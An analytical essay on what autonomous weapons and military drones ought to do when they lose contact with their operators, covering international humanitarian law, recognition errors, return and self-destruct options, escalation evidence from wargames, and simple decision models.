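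The ICRC wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that a user can watch what is happening, intervene and deactivate them in time. Where supervision isn't feasible, it would instead accept a weapon that reliably destroys or neutralises itself, with a backup feature that makes it inert once it has no further military purpose. It also wants a new treaty to limit how long such weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many attacks they make. The treaty would confine them to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would ban those that target people.

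These proposals cover only part of the problem of lost links. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target someone has already chosen. The proposals therefore cover a drone that loses contact and searches for another truck, but not one that completes its attack on the truck its operator chose, although Article 57 applies to both.

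Jensen replies that the law governs the quality of the decision, not who or what makes it. States have never agreed that a human must select each target. The people who "plan or decide upon" an attack include commanders far from the weapon, so someone is still responsible when the operator loses contact with it. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a position through bad weather without ever seeing the target, relying on the planners, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Jensen also quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

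Yet Jensen accepts that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers with its own sensors. A weapon without a link must rely on its sensors alone to detect that the truck is now full of civilians, or that a crowd has gathered beside it. Jensen regards this ability as a matter for designers and for the legal reviews that states carry out before they adopt a weapon, and expects that future systems may detect such changes as well as people do, or better.

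The ICRC's and Jensen's positions are closer than they first appear. A time limit and a map boundary can't detect a school bus, and neither the ICRC nor Jensen would accept them as the only safeguards on a weapon that searches for hours. Governments seem to hold a similar view. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, found that states seem to agree that armed forces may rely on autonomous functions to help meet their legal duties, but not without limit. The law probably allows a weapon to complete a short run at a target that a person chose and that it still has in view, but gives much less support to a long search by a weapon that can't recognise when it should stop.

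The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft by a United Nations group of government experts, would have states ensure that lethal autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a weapon with no link could comply through the mechanism alone, and the draft sets no deadline for the mechanism to act. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to keep the wording on the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

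Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose a new binding treaty and say that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Their opposition led to a weakened agreement in November 2026 that left open whether any future rules would be binding, CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). For now, legal limits on these weapons have to come mostly from Article 57.

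### What onboard recognition gets wrong

If a weapon without a link has to detect without an operator that an attack should stop, the accuracy of its recognition software matters legally as well as militarily. The software compares sensor data with a stored profile, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signature. It can miss a real target, which wastes a weapon, or match something that isn't a target, which may kill bystanders.

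In most of the well-known examples, the software fails to recognise something that is there. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software managed about 60%. In conditions such as snow, Maven's accuracy could fall below 30%. The same year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that car tyres laid on the wings of Russian bombers made it hard for many image-recognition models to identify the planes as aircraft. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes US Marines who tried to reach a camera system that engineers had trained to detect people walking. The system failed to detect the Marines who somersaulted towards it, the two who hid under a cardboard box and the one who dressed up as a fir tree.

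A US Air Force experiment, reported by Defense One in 2021, had a more worrying result. The Air Force trained a program to find a missile from an oblique angle, then gave it images taken from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while rating its own confidence at 90%. Letting a weapon that has lost contact attack only when its software is very confident would not be an effective safeguard if the software is just as confident when it is wrong.

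Smoke can also block the laser that guides a bomb, and false GPS signals can send a bomb off course. The ICRC argues that users must know how such measures, darkness and bad weather affect each sensor before they can judge an attack lawful. It also regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy is trying to fool them.

All these examples predate the AI-guided drones that Ukraine now uses in large numbers, so they illustrate ways of failing but don't give current error rates. In September 2025 a Ukrainian pilot still found AI targeting unreliable against vehicles on rough ground. The technology has since spread very quickly, which suggests that it works well enough against military vehicles near the front. Few civilians drive there, so targeting vehicles on a road 150 km behind the front is a much harder test.

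An error rate measured in one place is a poor guide to the danger in another, because the share of wrong targets depends on how much of the traffic is civilian. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. On a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military trucks, it will flag 18 of the trucks and about 20 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets will be wrong. On a track that only soldiers use, the same software will make almost no errors of that kind.

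People make these mistakes too. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half the civilian casualties US forces caused, and human operators made most of the errors. But humans made nearly all the identifications there, so their share of the errors can't show that software would have done better. Work also recalls the USS Vincennes, a US warship whose overloaded crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board.

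A working link gives an operator the chance to catch a software mistake, but the operator may still miss it. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

### Returning home

The law also applies to what a weapon does after it breaks off an attack. The first paragraph of Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen quotes the legal scholars Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft should be able to avoid civilian air traffic, and should not crash into civilian objects when its link fails. A cautious default that crashes a drone into a village might satisfy the duty to cancel an attack but still breach the duty of constant care.

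An aircraft that loses contact with its operator gets home safely only if its stored route is sound, its software starts the return, and it can determine its position. US forces have had trouble with all three.

On 13 September 2009 a US Air Force crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so the Air Force sent a crewed jet to shoot it down over a remote part of the north. The lost-link default should have made the Reaper circle or fly home, so either it had failed to start or the route was wrong. The Air Force prevented a border crossing only because it had a fighter close enough to catch the drone. An army that flies thousands of small drones a day can't send a jet after each one that strays.

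On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from southern Maryland. The helicopter failed to follow its lost-link procedure and flew 23 miles (37 km) north-north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault. Operators regained control after about half an hour and landed the helicopter safely. This was a peacetime test with other ground stations available to take over, and few weapons lose their links in such favourable conditions.

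Iran announced on 4 December 2011 that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret US stealth drone, and soon showed it on television, apparently almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists had jammed the control link, which made the drone switch to autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side has published conclusive evidence, but what the engineer described would have been difficult, because military GPS signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate than civilian ones.

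If the engineer was right, the drone's cautious default led to its capture. If US officials were right, a fault brought the drone down, and nothing on board destroyed it before Iranian forces reached it. Either way, the United States lost the aircraft's secrets, and Iran later displayed drones modelled on it.

A successful return can also cause harm. An enemy who follows a drone home will find the people who launched it, which is a serious danger for a small team hiding in a cellar a few kilometres from the front. If the drone crashes on the way, the enemy may find the same location in its memory. Corbett's scouting drone, which flies back towards its operator to report what it has found, would risk exposing the operator's position on every mission. The team can set a recovery point well away from its own position, but then somebody has to collect a drone that may still have a live warhead.

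A detour around a neutral country may need more fuel than the drone has left. The pilot or planner also has to choose the route before knowing where the link will fail, so one that was safe at the start of the mission may be poor two hours later.

### Waiting and landing

Loitering works well when the interruption is short or local. The portable jammers that Russian units use reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that withdraws half a kilometre and circles there has a good chance of regaining contact with its operator. Circling inside the jammed area achieves nothing. If a satellite company switches off its service across a whole region, a circling drone can run out of fuel before it finds a signal.

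A drone that circles while it waits to regain contact is also an easy target, because it flies slowly along a path that gunners can predict and its operator can't order it to dodge. In the spring of 2025 Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, US defence officials told the Associated Press. Nothing suggests that lost links caused those losses, but they show how vulnerable a slow aircraft is near air defences even when a crew is flying it.

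Soldiers at the front may be able to shoot down a small drone with rifles if it stays in the air a few extra minutes. The wreck then falls among the people it was attacking, which is always worse for the drone's owner, though often better for civilians.

A drone that runs low on fuel while circling may have to land with its explosives on board. If it lands in enemy territory, soldiers can reuse the warhead and engineers can study the electronics, but children can also find it before they do.

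### Self-destruction

Self-destruction seems to avoid most of these problems, because a destroyed drone can't reveal a base, cross a border or fall into enemy hands. Falling debris poses little danger over open country, but a drone that explodes over a town may hurt people whom its original attack would never have touched. If the aircraft is the size of a Reaper, the wreckage could do more harm than the warhead.

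The mechanism may also fail. The best-documented example comes from cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets. Israel's M85 bomblet had a fuse that was supposed to destroy it if it didn't explode on impact, and its makers expected very few failures. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined the remnants of M85s that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon in the 2006 war and put the failure rate at about 10%. Drones have different fuses and more electronics, so their failure rate may be much lower. But the M85 had also performed well in tests, where conditions are easier on a fuse than in combat.

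Even a small failure rate leaves many live explosives when armies use weapons in bulk. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that forces in Ukraine launch 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month. If one flight in ten triggered a self-destruct device, and the device failed one time in ten, the failures would leave 2,000 live warheads on the ground every month. But simple drones that crash after jamming already leave live warheads behind, so a device that works nine times out of ten would be a big improvement for those drones.

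A backup helps if a weapon's self-destruct mechanism fails. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most cluster munitions and exempts a few designs only if each bomblet has both a self-destruct mechanism and a separate self-deactivation feature. Self-deactivation makes the bomblet inert, for example when the fuse's battery runs out. The ICRC asks for the same combination in autonomous weapons that users can't supervise. If each mechanism failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, only one weapon in a hundred would stay live. A hard crash might break both at once, though, so the real figure could be higher. Nobody who finds an unexploded drone can tell by looking whether the backup has worked, so people have to stay away until a clearance team has checked the area.

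A weapon that keeps searching for targets after losing contact may strike before it self-destructs, just as it may during the delay on any lost-link timer. Self-destruction therefore works as a cautious default only if the weapon stops attacking when the link is lost. The UN draft's list of mechanisms does not distinguish between weapons that stop attacking at that point and those that continue until they self-destruct.

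### Harms prevented and harms moved

When cautious defaults work, they almost completely prevent harm from attacks that are no longer justified because the situation changed after contact was lost. A weapon that has stopped attacking won't kill a soldier who has since surrendered, a family that has borrowed the targeted truck or a patrol that has moved into the target area. It also won't keep attacking after a truce that its operator can't tell it about. Stopping doesn't require the weapon to understand what it sees, so it offers protection that no current recognition software can match.

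Cautious defaults shift most of the other harms onto other people. A drone that flies home may endanger its launch team. One that blows itself up may hurt the people underneath, and a warhead that fails to explode may injure a farmer years later. If the drone lets an ammunition truck escape, that ammunition may kill soldiers. In some battles, these harms will be greater than the harm that stopping prevents.

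However, they are easier to reduce. Before launch, planners can use information they already have to move a recovery point, route a drone around a town or fit a better fuse, but they can't know who will be standing beside the truck.

A cautious default is also less dangerous when it fails. When the Fire Scout's default failed, the helicopter flew into restricted airspace and did no damage. A comparable fault in a weapon searching for targets on its own could lead to an attack on the wrong people. This is a reason to stop if the link fails early, if civilians also use the target, or if the weapon has not yet found its target. It matters much less in the last seconds of an attack on a tank that is still in view, because little is likely to change before impact and a drone that breaks off still has to dispose of its warhead somewhere.

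## Could a weapon that carries on alone start or widen a war?

An attack on the wrong target harms the people near it, but it can do far more damage if their government hits back. Strategists call it escalation when a conflict becomes more violent, spreads to new places or draws in new countries. One more strike on a supply truck changes little in the middle of a war, but it could start the fighting between two armed states in a standoff.

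No war has yet started because a drone lost its link, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which officers or officials work through a fictional crisis.

### Attacks that arrive after the order to stop

A government may change its mind while its weapons are in the air. On 24 June 2025, hours into a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israeli jets were on their way to bomb Iran in response to missile fire. After President Trump telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Israel hit only one radar site. A government that can radio its pilots to turn back cannot recall a drone that has lost its link and is set to complete its mission by default.

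The number of weapons in the air is the launch rate multiplied by the average flight time. At the estimated Ukrainian rate of 280 remote-controlled drones an hour, with flights averaging half an hour, about 140 would be in the air when a truce began. If a third had lost their links and all of those were set to carry on, about 47 would continue their attacks during the truce.

An army that knows when a truce will begin can keep its weapons from attacking afterward by stopping launches early enough. It needs notice equal to the longest time any of its weapons can keep attacking. That is less than an hour for short-range drones but can be nine hours for a Harpy NG. Negotiators can build this delay into a planned truce, but a sudden order to stand down in a crisis leaves no time for it.

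Attacks made after a peace treaty is signed don't always restart a war. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a treaty in Ghent, because the news had not crossed the Atlantic. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured, but peace still followed the next month. Both governments wanted the war to end, and both could see why their armies had not heard about the treaty. But after an attack by a disconnected drone, the victim would have to take the other side's word that the link had failed.

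### Accidents that look deliberate

It is doubtful that the other side would believe such an explanation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) discusses a warning that an accident involving military AI would be very hard to de-escalate if a rival read it as aggression. Governments usually settle such incidents by showing each other evidence of what went wrong, but the owner of an AI system may be unable to explain the failure convincingly or promise that it won't happen again.

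If the link was lost, the owner can explain the attack more simply by saying that contact failed and the weapon followed its program. But a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same. The victim may also ask why the weapon had that program. If the victim's jammers cut the link, each side can blame the other.

Something close to this happened in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course, but Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. The drones killed nobody, and the allies responded with consultations and extra air patrols.

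Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran an experiment on how experts handle an accident with an autonomous weapon. They divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team played advisers to the US president during a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats.

In the first half, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew was trained. In the second half, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate, and others faced a China that wanted to maintain the status quo.

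China's attitude affected what the teams chose, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. An estimated 65% of teams that had made de-escalatory choices in the first half still took aggressive action after the accident, give or take about 14 percentage points, compared with 94% of teams that had already been aggressive.

These results suggest that politics matters more than the machine once an accident has happened. But the players were on the side whose weapon had misfired, so the experiment can't show how a government responds when it is the victim, which is the more important question. The experiment also did not involve a lost link.

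*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), an article in Vox, describes a related game at Stanford's Hoover Institution that put the players on the Chinese side. Joshua Keating, a journalist, was in a group advising China's president on whether to turn on an AI system that coordinated the fleet's defences and had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a human give the final order to fire, and none relaxed that rule as the crisis grew worse. The script then had the system malfunction and kill American troops anyway. The game shows how reluctant the players were to let a machine fire alone, but it can't show how likely the malfunction or the angry American response would be, because the designers scripted both.

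Real accidents have led to less escalation. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three Chinese journalists, which caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. Iran did not go to war over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, even though American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire that day. China and Iran were both far weaker than the United States at the time. Keating notes that relations with China were also comparatively friendly in 1999, and a similar mistake today would involve a much stronger China that is on worse terms with the United States.

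### Signals that a disconnected weapon can't send

Governments in a crisis bargain partly through what their forces do. They move a ship closer, pull it back, or hold fire for a day to see whether the other side does the same. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary by the defence researcher Burgess Laird, warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack during such a pause.

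A leader who orders a pause in fighting can't stop weapons that have lost contact. If most of a force stops shooting but a few drones keep attacking, the enemy may decide that the pause was a trick.

Some strategists see an advantage in giving up control. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and one can force the other to swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Keating recounts how Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, applied this idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He imagined President Kennedy programming weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade. The threat might have been more believable than a promise that people would fire, but Kennedy would have had to trust the machines not to make a mistake. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make even nuclear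 threats more effective.

By the same reasoning, a mission-completion default could discourage jamming, because an enemy would gain less by cutting the link. This only works if the enemy knows about the setting, which is in software and can't be seen by satellite. The default would also take effect when the link failed without enemy interference. The Predator crews who lost contact in 2016 and 2017 did so because of technical faults.

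### What happened in RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, explored several of these dangers together. The game was set in a future where China dominated the region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

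Players changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to show resolve, so some signalling was still possible. During the game, machines acting at high speed also led to escalation that nobody had intended. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, and that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

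Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. Instead the fighting spread until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Wong said the machines had escalated in ways the humans hadn't expected and couldn't manage.

RAND rightly called its work exploratory. It ran a single game, with no matching game in which people made all the decisions, so it couldn't separate the effect of the machines from that of a tense scenario. The game also tested speed and autonomy in general, not what weapons do when they lose contact.

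### Machines that react to each other

The fear that two automated forces could escalate to a major war before anyone intervened comes partly from finance. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs responded to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% within minutes before recovering in less than an hour. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre draws the comparison and calls the military version a "flash war". A five-second halt in trading of an important futures contract in Chicago helped end the crash, but two hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that could halt them both.

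A lost link makes this kind of spiral more likely only for weapons that search for new targets. A drone finishing an attack on a target its operator chose reacts to the enemy only to keep that target in view. It may provoke a response, but it won't answer with another attack. But if the enemy turns on an air-defence radar because drones are approaching, a drone that hunts radars has a new target, and the loss of that radar may lead the enemy to fire at something else. Both sides' weapons would also have to meet in large numbers for long enough to keep the exchange going. That could happen between two fleets, but a few disconnected drones would soon run out of fuel or explosives.

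### Governments often shrug off the loss of a drone

The strongest evidence against these fears comes from drones that enemies have destroyed. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two countries were already close to conflict over Iran's nuclear programme and attacks on shipping. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump made much the same point at the time, saying "We had nobody in the drone."

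The loss of the drone came closer to causing an attack than that reply suggests. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped a strike on three Iranian sites ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. The strike was prevented because this late change of orders reached the forces in time.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) compares two other incidents. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the following month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

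Pairs of real incidents differ in too many ways to prove much, so Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five had half an hour to plan a US response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The scenario was identical for every team except that four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, while three lost a similar crewed plane, with four people dead.

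None of the teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats, fighter escorts and shows of force. One player joked about where to bury the survivors. All three teams that lost a crew proposed strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said "the gloves are off".

Seven games is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average wanted a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. Elected leaders and officers from other countries might choose differently, and Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated drone losses could wear down a government's patience.

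All of this concerns what happens when somebody destroys a drone. The responses were mild because nobody died, so they are weak evidence that an attack *by* a drone would be as easy to forgive. If a drone loses its link, carries on and kills 20 sailors, their government will care very little that the drone had no pilot, because it will be in the same position as the three teams that lost a crew.

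Lin-Greenberg's findings therefore favour cautious defaults in a crisis. If a drone turns back or ditches in the sea, its owner may lose some money and be embarrassed, but governments seem able to tolerate that. Completing the attack does not limit the consequences in this way.

They also suggest that the default will matter often. Because losing a drone does leaders little political harm, they send drones where they would hesitate to send people. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, describes the result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. Jamming a drone is a milder step than shooting it down, so crews on tense patrols should expect a rival to try it.

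### When stopping makes a war more likely

Cautious defaults can be dangerous too. An army whose drones all turn back when they lose contact could be nearly disarmed as soon as jamming begins. Its commanders would know this beforehand, which would give them a reason to bomb the jammers early or launch their drones while the links still worked.

An army whose drones need links to their operators has a reason to attack before the enemy starts jamming. For example, 100 such drones might hit 60 targets if the army attacked first, but only 10 once jamming had begun. If the drones could carry on without links and hit 50 targets, waiting would mean 10 fewer hits instead of 50, and the army could more easily give diplomacy another day. Nuclear strategists have the same worry about missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, because their owner has to use them or lose them.

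The argument is sound for the side that owns the weapons, but it leaves out the enemy. Laird, in RAND's commentary, points out that a state facing fast autonomous weapons would fear a sudden and crippling attack, and might strike first to prevent it. A mission-completion default can thus ease the pressure on its owner while increasing the pressure on the enemy. Which effect is larger depends on what the weapons can reach. Short-range drones defending a beach threaten only those who come near it, but drones that can fly 1,000 km and attack airfields without a link give the other side a good reason to destroy them on the ground.

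Cautious defaults also give the defender a way to stop an attack without killing anyone. If jamming sends the drones home, both governments can step back with nobody dead. If the drones keep coming, the defender has to shoot them down or hit the people launching them. Lin-Greenberg writes in a later book, quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Jamming is one of the lowest rungs, and a mission-completion default removes it.

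The danger of being disarmed is greatest for a force that relies on radio-controlled drones and little else. Most armies also have artillery, crewed aircraft and missiles that need no link after launch. But the United States is developing fleets of cheap drones to create what planners call a "hellscape" for a Chinese invasion force crossing to Taiwan. If those drones depended on links that China could jam in the first hour, American commanders might feel pressure to use them early. They could relieve much of that pressure by improving the links or keeping some weapons that don't need a link, without setting every drone to carry on when it loses contact. None of the wargames by RAND, Lin-Greenberg or Lamparth and colleagues tested this argument, so its practical importance is still a matter of judgement.

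### Patrol, crisis and open war

On a peacetime patrol there is normally no approved attack to complete. If the link fails, the cause is probably an accident, and the worst outcome of stopping the mission is a lost aircraft. The default should therefore be cautious. Planners should worry mainly about the route home, because a drone that strays across a border can cause a crisis even if it never fires.

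The choice is harder in a crisis, when drones may be armed and may have permission to fire if the other side does. Suppose a commander has authorised an attack on a ship that appeared to be preparing to launch missiles, and contact then fails. The ship may be about to fire, but a mistaken attack would do more harm in a crisis than at any other time, because it could start the war that both governments are trying to avoid. Leaders are also more likely to change their orders from hour to hour. A cautious default is still usually right, unless the attack is in its last seconds or the force has no other way to defend itself.

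Once the two sides are fighting openly, another attack on an enemy tank adds almost nothing to the risk of escalation between them, so the case for finishing an attack on a selected target is much stronger. A weapon could still widen the war by hitting a neutral country's ship, crossing an ally's border or striking a kind of target that both sides had so far left alone. Most of that risk comes from weapons that search for targets, or that fly a long way after losing contact.

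No single default suits all three situations, so somebody has to change the setting at the right moment. Crews under pressure forget such things, as the Predator crew did with its emergency route in 2016. The situation may also change between a weapon's takeoff and its arrival.

Changing the default can raise tension. If one side learns that its rival has switched every drone to mission completion, it may see this as preparation for an attack, as governments once did with the mobilisation of reserves. Setting the default for each mission, with a time limit on permission to attack, would partly avoid both this problem and that of drones attacking after a truce begins. A drone already in the air would lose its permission within minutes of the truce, and no government would need to switch its whole force at once.

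### Missions near nuclear forces

The radars, air defences and command posts that protect an army in a conventional war often also help protect its nuclear weapons. Laird gives the example of a war in the Baltic around 2030, in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO means only to push back an invasion, but Russian leaders could see the attacks as the start of an attempt to disable their nuclear forces, and might feel pressure to use those forces while they still could.

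Drones have already hit targets tied to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia responded only with conventional weapons. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that helps to warn of incoming nuclear missiles, and in Operation Spiderweb a year later they struck bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up by destroying Russia's. The same damage from American drones during a confrontation with Russia would be far more alarming.

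Mobile missile launchers are an especially bad target for a weapon that searches alone. China has missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the picture from a drone's camera doesn't show which is inside, even to a human operator. But an operator with a working link can ask someone with better intelligence, or obey an order to leave the launchers alone because the other side has begun to panic.

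During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of contact with Moscow while American ships dropped depth charges around it, and its captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. According to accounts of the incident, another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it, but a drone running a stored program has nobody on board who could object.

Stopping also carries risks near nuclear forces. A drone that circles over a missile base while it waits for a signal looks like a threat, and the shortest way home may pass over another base. But planners can choose the waiting area and the route in advance, which they can't do for a weapon that picks its own targets. A disconnected weapon should therefore almost never be allowed to search for targets near nuclear forces. Finishing an attack on a fixed target could be acceptable in open war, if political leaders have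 approved that target and would still accept the consequences of hitting it when the weapon arrives.

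## How does deliberate jamming change the choice?

An enemy with a jammer can decide when to use it, and has more reason to do so if drones turn back when they lose contact. Accidental causes of signal loss, such as a hill in the way, don't depend on how the drone responds. A default that is best when links fail by accident may therefore be the wrong one against an enemy, because it can make link failures more common.

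### When links fail by chance

Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft*, worked out how to choose a default when nobody is trying to cut the link. In their scenario, a drone loses contact with its pilot while watching a wildfire with crewed aircraft nearby. If it stays, it keeps collecting useful information, but it may malfunction or hit one of the other aircraft.

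The states of such a model describe the drone's situation, including whether the link is still down. The basic choice is whether to continue the surveillance or break it off. Surveillance earns a reward, a malfunction or collision carries a penalty, and the best policy has the highest average total. The model also allows for the link to come back, which can make it worth waiting a little longer. But it treats the pilot who then takes over as "boundedly rational", meaning that the pilot tries to choose well but sometimes gets it wrong. The Predator crew in the 2016 accident would fit that description.

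Kim's doctoral thesis, *Optimal planning with rare catastrophic events* (2016), treats the wildfire problem as a decision the planner makes only once. This framing suits a lost-link default, since nobody can revise the default after contact fails.

Collisions are so rare that their risk is hard to measure by simulation. If one flight in 10,000 ends in a collision, with a penalty of 100,000 points, the average penalty is 10 points per flight. But about nine in ten batches of 1,000 simulated flights will contain no collision, and in those batches the risk will look like zero. Kim and colleagues used a technique called multilevel splitting, in which the program copies a simulated flight whenever it gets closer to disaster and continues each copy separately. This produces more simulations of the dangerous flights, and their estimates converged at a 25% higher rate as a result. The technique improves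 how a policy is calculated, but whether drones should stop or carry on still depends on how much the surveillance is worth and how bad a collision would be.

An enemy may jam a drone's link because of what the drone will do after losing contact. Planners sometimes overlook this and treat an enemy like a wildfire, which cannot respond to the drone's behaviour. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets out a method for sending drones through contested areas, and suggests that the same method would work for drones that put out wildfires. It assumes that planners have a detailed map of the threats and the risk of passing through each one, though it accepts that these estimates will be uncertain when the situation is changing. An enemy who moves jammers in response to the drones' behaviour is a harder problem, because the plan then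 affects where the threats are.

### What a drone should do after losing its link

A small example makes the difference easier to see. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real weapon.

- Destroying the target is worth 10 points.
- The drone succeeds 80% of the time with a link and 50% of the time without one.
- Without a link, there is a 2% chance of a wrongful attack, one that hits people or objects the drone should have spared. A wrongful attack costs 300 points.
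- With a link, the example ignores wrongful attacks. This is generous to operators, who also make mistakes.

If the drone loses its link and continues, the expected gain from the target is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points and the expected loss from a wrongful attack is 0.02 × 300 = 6 points, for a total of −1. Aborting scores 0, so it is slightly better. The two options would be equal if the penalty for a wrongful attack were 250 points, because 2% of 250 is 5.

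If a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 300 points, the choice depends on whether the chance of one is above or below 1.67%. An army would find it very hard to tell which. If the true chance were 2%, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no wrongful attacks in 100 lost links, and commanders who saw none might conclude that continuing was worth +5 points. Distinguishing 1.67% from 2% with reasonable confidence would take about 7,000 lost links, and somebody would have to investigate the result of each one.

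Software that learns from experience has the same trouble. In *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017) gave a standard learning program a repeated choice between two options. One normally lost about 30 points and the other about 70, but each had a 10% chance of losing 1,000 instead. With a setting that suited a version of the problem without catastrophes, the program picked the better option only 60% of the time.

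### What happens when the enemy can respond

The comparison so far covers only missions on which the link has failed. A programmer choosing the default before launch also has to consider the missions on which the link survives, which are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points each. If the enemy jams a share *p* of missions, a drone that aborts when jammed averages 8(1 − *p*) points per mission, and one that continues averages 8(1 − *p*) − *p*.

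| How often the enemy jams | Score if drones abort | Score if drones continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of missions under either default | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 90% if drones abort, 10% if they continue | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 90% of missions under either default | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Aborting is always slightly better if the default has no effect on jamming, but continuing is far better if aborting makes the enemy jam nearly every mission. The weapon and the harm from a mistake are the same in every row, so the choice in this example depends on how the enemy behaves.

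If drones that continue face jamming on 10% of missions, aborting becomes the worse choice once it raises jamming above 11.25%. The threshold is this low because the assumed penalty for a wrongful attack, 300 points, is close to the break-even penalty of 250. If the penalty were 1,000 points, jamming would have to rise to about 29% before continuing was better.

If a commander considers wrongful attacks bad enough, no amount of extra jamming justifies continuing. Over 100 missions, drones that continue and face 10% jamming destroy 77 targets on average and make 0.2 wrongful attacks. Drones that abort and face 90% jamming destroy only 8 targets but make no wrongful attacks. Continuing therefore gains 345 targets for each wrongful attack. A commander who thinks one wrongful attack is worse than failing to destroy 345 targets should choose to abort.

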